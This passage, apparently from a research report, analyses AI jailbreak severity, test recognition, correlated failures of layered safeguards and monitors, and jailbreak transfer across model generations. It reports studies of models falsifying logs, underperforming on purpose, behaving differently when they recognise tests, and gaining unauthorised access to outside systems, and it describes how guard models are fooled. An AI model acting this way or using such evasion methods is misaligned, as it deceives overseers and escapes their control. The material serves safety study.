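Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak could score high on one and low on the other. Capability gain also falls if the model produces many false leads, because the attacker needs expertise to sort through them.

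The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak had already exposed a serious unknown flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to fix it.

In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that exposes the flaw would be rated severe in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find it then. Today the same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain, and the scoring would stop there, however broad or easy to use the technique is. The model behaves the same way in both cases, and only the other available tools have changed.

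In this example severity falls over time, but a new model can push it up again. As a rough sketch, let M be what the jailbroken model can do and T what attackers can do without it, so that the capability gain is

G = M − T.

If the newest model (M) and the open-weight models attackers can already use (T) both improve by r each month, and T is k months behind M, then the gap between them (G) is rk. With steady progress, a leak from the newest model always gives attackers about k months' advantage. The advantage grows if progress speeds up or if open-weight models, now several months behind in cybersecurity, fall further behind.

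A relative scale works for judging a single jailbreak, but it would be a poor measure of overall danger. If every freely available model became good at breaking into networks, a jailbreak that unlocked the same ability in a closed model would score zero, even though the public would be less safe than before.

A case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) shows that the effect of a refusal depends on what other tools the user has. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert influence operation against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the operation had gone ahead without it. The wider campaign also used AI models that the operators ran themselves, especially Chinese ones. The refusal worked as intended but apparently did not prevent the operation, so getting past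 it would probably have added little. Much of this evidence comes from the user's own reports, though OpenAI found online activity consistent with some of the tactics in them.

### Protections triggered by capability thresholds

If a leak from a more capable model does more harm, it makes sense to strengthen safeguards as models improve. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company has to upgrade its protections. When Anthropic first applied the stricter ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) standard, the policy committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Its plan for ASL-3 combined real-time classifiers with monitoring, access controls, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and procedures for responding quickly to new ones.

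Other organisations have begun to propose thresholds for cybersecurity. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), these thresholds are meant to signal when a model meaningfully amplifies a threat, for example by automating a multi-stage intrusion.

Anthropic released one model under two sets of safeguards, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the protections depend on the user as well as the model. This spares Anthropic from choosing between withholding a useful tool from defenders and giving it to criminals. But someone who fully bypassed Fable 5's safeguards would have the abilities of Mythos 5, so a serious failure would be more harmful than with a weaker public model. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic also promised some government partners expanded early access to future models that materially advance capabilities.

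Thresholds work only if the developer can tell when a model has crossed one, which has become difficult. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks before the model's release (METR, 2026). Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before, and METR could not use the tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement partly on the trend from earlier models and on a little extra information from Anthropic.

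According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), by August, models scored so high on Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research that the tests could no longer measure further improvement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

A model may pass a threshold before anyone is sure it has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

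The protections required once a model crosses a threshold also may not work. In the same August report, as ai.rud.is notes, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The gap affected Anthropic's assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

### When limited ability is the main protection

The same report raised Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment here means that the model itself pursues harmful ends, whatever its users want. The first claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would help them cause harm unnoticed. The report acknowledges that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes and might change suddenly as models get larger.

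*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment of this argument in October. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

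The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the reviewers did not test the monitoring themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change during the company's review.

If METR is right, the low rating may not last. A model's inability to do something harmful stops being a safeguard once a successor can do it, whereas a classifier that works well might continue to work on the next model. In one small example, GPT-5.5 held back in AISI's simulated scenarios mostly because the attack seemed difficult.

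### Models that recognise tests

Developers decide whether a model is safe enough to release largely by testing it. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, the tests will make it look safer than it is.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the situations it classifies as real and in none it classifies as tests. If it recognises 99% of test cases, its measured failure rate is 1% × 2%, or 0.02%. If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, its failure rate in use, with the same safeguards, is 95% × 2%, or 1.9%, which is 95 times higher.

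Recognition rates like these are realistic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.2 was asked to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones as tests. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of traditional tests as tests, according to the technology news site The Decoder. But the 2% and the zero in the example are invented, and a model that can identify a test when asked won't necessarily behave differently in it. Some of those traditional tests measured coding skill, where a model may have little reason to behave differently.

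OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) gives better evidence about where recognition of tests comes from. It examines versions of the company's o3 model from a stage of training meant to improve capabilities, before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model's written reasoning mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though nobody had trained the model on such tests. In capability tests, the share stayed at zero.

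The model also did more of what the researchers call metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor its work. Longer reasoning alone doesn't explain the increase, because it also appeared in a test where the total length stayed about the same. The researchers suspect that metagaming is broadly useful for getting high rewards. If so, it may be a side effect of the training that makes models more capable.

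A model may recognise a test without writing that down, so a developer cannot solve the problem by discarding every transcript in which the model mentions one. In one audit, Anthropic chose its main case studies from transcripts without such mentions, but acknowledged that this was far from enough to rule out subtler forms of recognition. METR (2026) had earlier reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and its main disagreement was that test recognition might have weakened the results.

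OpenAI's main response is to make tests more realistic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying information and the old model's last reply, and had a new model write a replacement. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. When the rate of a bad behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts did so in seven.

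Replaying conversations that people had with an older model can fail to predict how a new model will behave, because people may ask a more capable model to do different things. For one behaviour in GPT-5.4, this method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. It also cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, which could include the most dangerous kinds.

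A model can also do harm by mistaking a real situation for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An outside partner had built the tests and told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. The models ran without the cyber safeguards of the released products, so these were not failures of deployed systems. Because the models had been told they were in a simulation, the incidents are weak evidence that models make this mistake unprompted.

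### Stronger models can also follow rules better

Following a safety rule takes ability too. A rule with several exceptions is hard to apply, and a model that understands a request well is more likely to notice what is wrong with it. GPT-4 detected all 100 harmful examples in Qi's fine-tuning data, while weaker screening tools missed most of them. Even Mythos 5 occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions in METR's difficult tasks, so further gains may be possible.

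Some newer models have also behaved much better than their predecessors, as Mythos 5.1 did in AISI's simulated scenarios. But that result could be due mostly to better safety training, or to the model recognizing tests more often, rather than to greater capability.

The o3 study separates the effects of capability training and safety training more clearly. During capability training, the rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed high in many of the alignment tests, so greater capability alone did not improve the model's conduct. The table compares a version from late in capability training with the released model, which had also received safety training.

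| Test | Samples with metagaming | Samples with misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log to avoid a penalty | 54.9% to 2.7% | 95.2% to 0.7% |
| Deliberately doing badly on a test to avoid restrictions | 23.5% to 54.5% | 1.7% to 10.8% |

The first result is the study's best evidence that a capable model can learn to follow rules. OpenAI cannot yet tell whether the model learned to act well for the right reasons or only stopped writing down its thoughts about the test. The same training did not help in the other test, where metagaming and misconduct both increased.

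More recent results from OpenAI are also mixed. The company used 120,000 sessions that employees had run with GPT-5.4 to simulate using GPT-5.5 as an internal coding agent. In the simulation, GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. OpenAI made this comparison before deploying GPT-5.5 internally, which gave it a chance to respond before employees relied on the model.

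## Do several safeguards fail independently?

Safety training, classifiers and system prompts have all failed in use, so developers stack them and expect one layer to catch what another misses. The usual argument for this defence in depth is that if three layers each miss 10% of harmful requests and their misses are independent, only 0.1% of those requests (10% × 10% × 10%) get through all three.

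If three layers of safeguards each miss 10% of harmful requests and fail independently, 10% × 10% × 10%, or 0.1%, of those requests get through. Independence means that a request that has passed one layer is no more likely than any other harmful request to pass the next. If the second and third layers instead each miss half of the harmful requests that reach them, 10% × 50% × 50%, or 2.5%, get through, which is 25 times as many. A developer who tested each layer separately could still measure a 10% miss rate for each and not notice the difference.

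Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relation for two layers that check the same request. The share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. If both rates are 10%, the pair misses 1% when ρ is 0 and about 5% when ρ is 0.44. When ρ is 1, the pair misses 10% and the second layer adds nothing.

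### Why separate layers miss the same requests

Decades before chatbots, Knight and Leveson tested programs that people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which recounts the experiment, explains that people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. It also cites evidence that language models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, so a developer who uses one model to check another may miss errors that both make.

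Layers can fail together even if their designs have nothing in common, because some harmful requests are harder to recognise than others. Suppose one harmful request in ten is hard to recognise, and each of three layers misses 91% of the hard requests and 1% of the easy ones. Each layer then misses 10% overall. Even if the layers fail independently within each group, about 7.5% of harmful requests get past all three, and almost all of those are hard.

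### Tests of layers in combination

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards that check an agent's proposed actions before it carries them out. One safeguard was a set of 174 text-matching rules, and the others were language models acting as judges. The test included 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked.

Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of these actions. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action about 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time, so the second judge missed about half of what the first missed. Pairing a judge with the rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but combining them with a judge reduced this to 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

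Yang expresses such results as a number of equivalent independent layers,

n = ln P / ln g,

where P is the share that the whole stack misses and g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. The two judges come to about 1.3 layers, and the rules with a judge to about 2.1. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. A DeepSeek model's misses overlapped with those of the other judges about as much as the misses of judges from a single company overlapped with each other.

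The result for rules is encouraging but fragile. It depends on only seven joint misses, and Yang does not claim to have established independence. The rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a collection about cloud services and similar systems, which the rules were not written to cover. Adding rules for cloud services improved the rule layer's own score but caught nothing that a stack with three judges had missed. No one adapted an attack to the safeguards, and an attacker who knows fixed rules can write something that matches none of them.

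Alotaibi and Ahmed used adaptive attacks. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small, old open-weight model, and used an automated search to seek answers to 100 harmful requests. The strongest safeguard was a guard model, a type of trained classifier. Without it, the search succeeded in 57% of attempts against the other six combined. The best of those six alone let through 65%, so combining them helped. But when the researchers attacked the six one at a time, only 47% of attempts succeeded against every one of them, so the combination was weaker than the separate tests suggested.

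Adding the guard model cut the attack success rate to 2%, compared with 3% for the guard alone, so the guard provided nearly all of the protection in this stack. It was weaker against a different automated attack, which got past it in 19% of attempts with about a thirtieth of the search budget.

Much of the overlap arose because the model answered some requests more readily than others even without safeguards. Among the other six safeguards, controlling for this difference removed 71% of the correlation. The researchers could not show that any two safeguards' failures were more correlated than the results of two runs of the same attack with no safeguard.

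The full stack was also nearly unusable. It refused 83% of 100 harmless requests written as counterparts to the harmful ones, while the model alone refused 8%. Adding up the safeguards' separate refusals would have predicted 60%. The actual rate was higher because some safeguards changed the model's input in ways that led to new refusals. Commercial safeguards are better tuned than these, but a developer still can't use separate tests of the parts to calculate how many harmless requests a stack will refuse.

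### Misses shared by a model and its monitors

The model's own refusals are also a safeguard, so a monitor that checks requests adds protection only on requests the model would answer. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured how well monitors do on those requests.

Karne took 647 harmful requests and prepared three versions of each that stated the same aim indirectly, directly or bluntly. Karne ran each version eight times on Google's open-weight model Gemma-4-31B and counted a version as answered if at least one reply complied. The model answered 340 of the indirect versions, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones.

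Four guard models that read the text and three monitors that read Gemma's activations then checked the same requests. Karne set each of the seven to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. All seven flagged blunt requests more often than indirect ones, so they were weakest on the wording that Gemma was most willing to answer. On the indirect versions, Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of the requests that Gemma refused and 4% of those it answered. The most consistent monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, caught 63% of the refused requests and 55% of the answered ones.

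A rough estimate from Karne's figures suggests that the model, Gemma, and one monitor, Qwen3Guard, tended to fail on the same prompts. Across all three wordings, Gemma answered about 22% of the prompts and Qwen3Guard missed about 24%. If these failures were independent, both would have failed on about 5% of the prompts, but both failed on about 14%. Real users would not choose the three wordings equally often, so the exact ratio of 14% to 5% means little outside this experiment.

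In Karne's test, combining monitors increased the number of missed requests. Karne looked at 344 requests that Gemma refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. The best single monitor missed 153. The best pair missed 163 when Karne held its combined false alarms to 1%, because each monitor then had to flag less. All seven together missed 184.

Karne's conclusion that the monitors share a blind spot is right about the model and its monitors, but less clear about the monitors themselves. On these 344 requests, most pairs of monitors jointly missed only slightly more than they would have if they failed independently, such as 163 instead of 149 for the best pair. The larger problem was that every monitor missed so many of the requests. This fits the idea that difficulty causes much of the overlap, since the softer wording of all 344 requests had already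 got past the model.

Karne trained Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests at all three levels of explicitness, so that wording alone no longer indicated the right label. The guard's detection rate on new indirect requests that Gemma answered rose from 24% to 89%. However, its false alarm rate on harmless questions containing violent-sounding words also rose, from 0.4% to 9.4%.

The monitors in this study checked only the request, and a classifier that also checks the reply might catch many of the harmful answers. The study used only single messages in English and included no commercial system. The results are therefore a strong warning about input monitors, but they don't show how many harmful answers would get through a complete product.

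### Guards that mistake refusal for safety

Classifiers that read replies have a weakness that also comes from the model they are supposed to back up. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, examined two datasets that developers use to train guard models. In one, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests were labelled "unharmful". A guard trained on this data can learn to treat the language of refusal as a sign of safety, even when the rest of the reply is harmful.

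The researchers tested for this shortcut by adding stock refusal phrases to harmful replies without changing the harmful content. WildGuard, which was trained on that dataset, changed its verdict from harmful to unharmful for 37.7% of 282 harmful replies with at least one of three refusal phrases. Unrelated sentences had this effect on only 0.7%. The shortcut also appeared in Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose training data is not public.

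Two guards trained on a wider variety of safe replies were much less affected, at about 5% each, close to their rates with unrelated sentences. The researchers also cut the average rate in seven guards from 16.4% to 3.4% without retraining, by switching off a small share of their internal components, with little loss of ordinary accuracy.

Using two guards that both rely on this shortcut could add little protection, although Feng and colleagues did not measure whether different guards failed on the same replies. A model that starts to refuse and then helps anyway would be a particular problem, because the refusal wording left in its reply could mislead the guard. The researchers inserted the phrases into benchmark replies, so the study doesn't show how often models write such replies on their own.

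### Failure modes shared by alignment techniques

Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, a paper for the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), ask the same question about methods for making the model itself safe. They compare seven techniques. Two are familiar, training on human feedback and training on AI feedback. The others are:

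- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model
- debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge
- representation engineering, which changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals
- iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems and trains them on the combined results

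They then consider seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Developers may be unwilling to make the sacrifices that safety requires. AI capabilities may become extreme or increase suddenly. A model may learn early to fake good behaviour, or several AI systems may collude. Fine-tuning may cause emergent misalignment. Judging a model's work may be no easier than doing it, which would undermine feedback. A model may also generalise from its training in a dangerous way.

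In the table, "Yes" means that Dung and Mai consider the technique vulnerable, a dash means they do not, and a question mark means they are unsure.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard judging | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
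| Weak-to-strong | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | ? | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | – | – | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | ? | – | ? | – | – | – |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |

In Dung and Mai's table, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same six weaknesses, and human feedback shares five of them. Debate and representation engineering overlap only on generalisation, so Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them. If the table is right, a developer that adds AI feedback to human feedback gets less extra protection than it would if the two techniques failed independently.

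All of these entries are Dung and Mai's judgements, which they call highly exploratory and uncertain. They report no experiments, and their text and table sometimes disagree. For example, in the table they mark iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. The entries show which techniques share a weakness, but not how strongly their failures are correlated, because the paper does not estimate how likely each condition is or how often a technique would fail under it. Dung and Mai cover only training methods and leave out monitoring and similar safeguards, which they consider promising additions because they work so differently.

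### Designs that reduce the overlap

Training layers on separate data can make them differ, but only if the data differs in the right respect. Yang's judges came from several companies and still missed many of the same actions. Feng and Karne each got better results with data chosen to break a particular shortcut. Both studies show that such data improves a single guard, but neither measured how much it reduces the overlap between two guards' misses.

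Another approach is to use a probe, which reads the model's internal activity. Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe, a small text classifier and a larger one on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier jailbreak attempts on weapons-related topics. Although all three had learned from similar data, the probe's scores were less correlated with the small classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with the small classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. This is good evidence that the source of a layer's information affects how independently it fails, but the test replayed old attacks, so it doesn't show how well the combination would stop new ones.

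Karne's probes showed no such advantage. They missed 259 and 270 of the 344 requests, more than any guard model except Llama Guard 3, and pairing a probe with a guard model did not make their misses clearly closer to independent. Gemma's internal signal of harm weakened when requests were worded indirectly, so a probe could miss a request for the same reason that Gemma answered it. Anthropic's probe also monitored the reply, which may explain part of the difference.

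Probes have even more trouble with adaptive attacks. One of the probes in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack blocked 89% of plain harmful requests but none of the requests that the search had optimised against it. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports that a probe can separate harmful from harmless requests well overall and still block legitimate work on the same topics as the harmful requests.

Account-level monitoring can cut off repeated attempts. If a classifier catches 95% of independent attempts and the developer closes an account after three blocks, the attacker's chance of succeeding before the account is closed is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, compared with about 64% over 20 attempts without closures. Someone who can keep opening new accounts gets around most of this protection. An attacker whose first attempt works may also leave no blocks, so the developer has to monitor for suspicious successes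 as well.

Limits on access, such as keeping an agent logged out of accounts or reserving the least restricted models for vetted organisations, depend even less on recognising a harmful request. They fail for other reasons, such as a stolen account or a mistake in vetting, so they have a good chance of still working when a classifier fails. None of the experiments above measured how much account monitoring or access limits add, so the case for them here is based only on how they work.

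## Which kinds of failure return with each new model generation?

Before releasing a new model, a developer can test it against the jailbreaks that worked on the previous one. If none of them work, the developer has fixed those failure instances (particular techniques or incidents), but the failure class (all failures with the same mechanism) may remain. For example, Anthropic's retrained classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report, but another way of presenting forbidden security work as ordinary repairs would be a new instance of the same class.

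Attackers benefit from this difference because they can reuse an idea without reusing the prompt. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) expect exact copies of public jailbreaks to do poorly because developers patch them, but expect the underlying mechanisms to keep working in new prompts. In GAO's covert tests, the published prompts failed and adapted ones succeeded, which is consistent with this expectation.

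### Old jailbreaks on new models

The company 0DIN pays researchers who report jailbreaks and tests each new model against its catalogue of known ones. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 of these jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5.

The last figure is a minimum because the suspension of Fable 5 cut the testing short. Hall does not give the size of the catalogue, so the 130 could be most of it or a small part. It is also unclear how many harmful requests a jailbreak had to get the model to answer to count as working. 0DIN sells a scanner that tests models for such weaknesses, so it has a commercial interest in showing that new models still have them, and less reason to exaggerate the improvement, which Hall credits to Anthropic.

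*JailMeter* (2026) re-ran 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that the methods generally worked less often on newer models, especially within the same family. But jailbreaks failed on some smaller models because the models could not follow complicated prompts and gave useless answers, so a low success rate did not always mean better safeguards.

OpenAI re-tests earlier jailbreaks on each new model so that old gaps stay closed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cover only the model's own refusals, and the classifiers around it may stop some of the requests it does not refuse.

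All lists of known jailbreaks favour new models to some extent. A jailbreak is usually listed because it worked on an earlier model, so a new model would score better on the list if its safeguards were equally weak but failed on different prompts.

### How much carries over between similar models

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much the successful prompts differ between models with nearly identical training. They took 25 pretraining datasets and used three small models from separate pretraining runs on each. They then made two versions of each model by applying the same safety training with the examples in a different order, which produced 150 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

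The researchers compared how often each prompt got past the refusals of two models. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that prompts that worked better against one model also worked better against the other. A prompt counts as reliable if it succeeds at least nine times in ten.

| What the two models share | Correlation | Chance that a prompt that works reliably on one also does on the other |
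|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same data, but separate runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Most of the change in which attack worked best came from the new pretraining run, even when the data stayed the same. Of 91 attack templates, the most effective was the same for both models in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs pretrained separately on the same data. Repeating the pretraining from the same random starting point made a match barely more likely, because small differences in how the chips did the calculations were enough to produce a different model.

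If large models behave this way, developers who repeat safety training on an existing base model will probably keep nearly the same weaknesses, while those who pretrain again will get a somewhat different set, including some that their old list of jailbreaks doesn't cover.

Much of the attacks' effectiveness carried over between models, although the paper's title emphasises the differences. Chang and colleagues took the tenth of prompts that worked most often on one model and tried them on models pretrained on different data, where they worked about 92% as often. The exact ranking of attacks, however, was unstable.

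If 0DIN's jailbreaks had all come from attacks on the older model in each comparison, these results suggest that about 41% of them would stop working reliably on an unrelated model with similar safety training. That figure uses the study's strictest measure, which requires a prompt to work nine times in ten on both models. The drop from 130 to 91 was 30%, so jailbreaks failing to transfer could explain it without any improvement in the safeguards. The drop from 91 to 11 was 88%, which is too large for this explanation and suggests that Fable 5's safeguards were better, even if the shortened test exaggerates the difference.

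The comparison is rough because the study's largest models had only one billion parameters and no classifiers around them. Its automatic judge also missed many refusals, although the researchers found the same pattern in a smaller set of answers they labelled by hand.

### How long it takes to find a new jailbreak

Skilled testers who can invent new attacks give better evidence about whether a class of failure has returned. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on two years of work with more than 30 AI systems. By then, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested.

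Some of these jailbreaks had become much harder to find. AISI compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert broke the first in ten minutes with a publicly known attack, but needed more than seven hours and a new attack to break the second.

This comparison covers only two unnamed models, possibly from different companies, and one subject that developers defend unusually well. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the work of AISI's testers, Davies describes a model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse but about ten minutes on other harmful requests. The time to break the latest models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. A developer could therefore report great progress on biology while users easily got other harmful answers from the same product.

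Davies calls time a rough measure. One problem is that the testers have also improved, so the 40-fold figure may understate how much the safeguards improved. Seven hours is still little work for an organised group with the right expertise, though AISI expects a novice to need far longer.

AISI attributes the improvement mainly to companies' investment in safeguards rather than to more capable models. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge accounted for less than 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks.

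AISI continued to find universal jailbreaks in 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI's testers needed six hours to develop one for GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

OpenAI searched automatically for universal jailbreaks of the next model, GPT-5.6, using computing equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a data-centre chip. With the safeguards on, the best jailbreak at first let the model complete 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, but none after OpenAI's fixes.

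AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its own tests of GPT-5.6, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. This is the clearest example in the record of a developer fixing individual failures without eliminating the broader type.

The testers had help that real attackers would lack. They could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitor, see the exact wording of its policy and get immediate feedback on what its classifiers had flagged. They found weaknesses in the safeguards that an outsider might need much longer to find. For the same reason, the times for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 do not show which model was harder to break.

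### FAR.AI's comparison of four companies

Each company and tester usually chooses its own attacks, which makes results hard to compare. FAR.AI addressed this in July 2026 by testing the main models of four companies with the same set of attacks.

Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. Some contain the harmful request, while others change its form or add something to it. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so the team tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 assembled by an experienced tester.

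The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cybersecurity. FAR.AI called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one domain. To reduce the amount of testing, the team first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. Those that worked on half of them were tested on a second set of 24, and those that passed this second stage were tested on all 72.

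| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among the expert's 500 | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

For cybersecurity alone, the estimate for Grok 4.5 was $24. These estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices. They also assume random search, and a skilled attacker would need far fewer attempts. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with about 6% of the random ones.

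The $14,000 figures are lower bounds because the searches behind them found no working combinations. If 0.3% of all combinations worked on a model, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none of them only about 5% of the time (0.997^1000). Zero successes are therefore good evidence that the true share is below roughly 0.3%. Even so, up to about 300,000 of the 100 million combinations could work, though a random search would seldom find one.

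The scoring was also strict, because the AI model that FAR.AI used to judge the answers missed 23.6% of the successes that human reviewers identified, while counting 2.3% of the failures as successes. If these errors were spread evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology the judge missed a third of the successes, so even a jailbreak that always worked would usually score below 75%. The low counts therefore mean that the team found few extremely reliable jailbreaks, but less reliable ones may have been common.

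A newer model from the same company is not necessarily harder to jailbreak. FAR.AI also compared Grok 4.5 with its predecessor, Grok 4.3. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. The same judge scored both models, so the improvement in biology is probably real. In the other four domains, the number of universal jailbreaks was about the same or higher on Grok 4.5, and random search found more on it overall.

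FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for the previous Anthropic and OpenAI models either, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Yet 0DIN counted 91 jailbreaks that worked on Opus 4.8, and AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours. Definitions partly explain the difference, since 0DIN's jailbreaks may have worked on only a few requests and so would not count as universal. FAR.AI also excluded adaptive attacks. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, but say they cost too much to run on this scale.

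*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that the weaknesses FAR.AI found can all be fixed because other companies already use suitable defences. The results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol support this for the attacks in the test, but not for adaptive attacks, since AISI got past GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round.

### Attacks designed for a particular defence

Two reviews of published defences suggest that adaptive attacks, which are designed for a specific defence, usually succeed. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr et al., 2020) re-tested methods meant to stop image classifiers from being fooled by slightly altered pictures. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) re-tested methods meant to protect language models from jailbreaks and prompt injection. In each review, nearly all of the defences failed, although their designers had generally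 reported good results.

Reviews five years apart found similar results on very different kinds of model, which is a good reason to doubt any new defence that has passed only static tests. These results do not mean that nearly all commercial safeguards would fail as easily. The reviewers chose which defences to attack and mostly tested them one at a time, without the account monitoring that can stop a real attacker after a few attempts. They tested whether a determined expert could succeed, so their results are a poor guide to how much time or money an ordinary attacker would need.

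### The six mechanisms from 2023 to 2026

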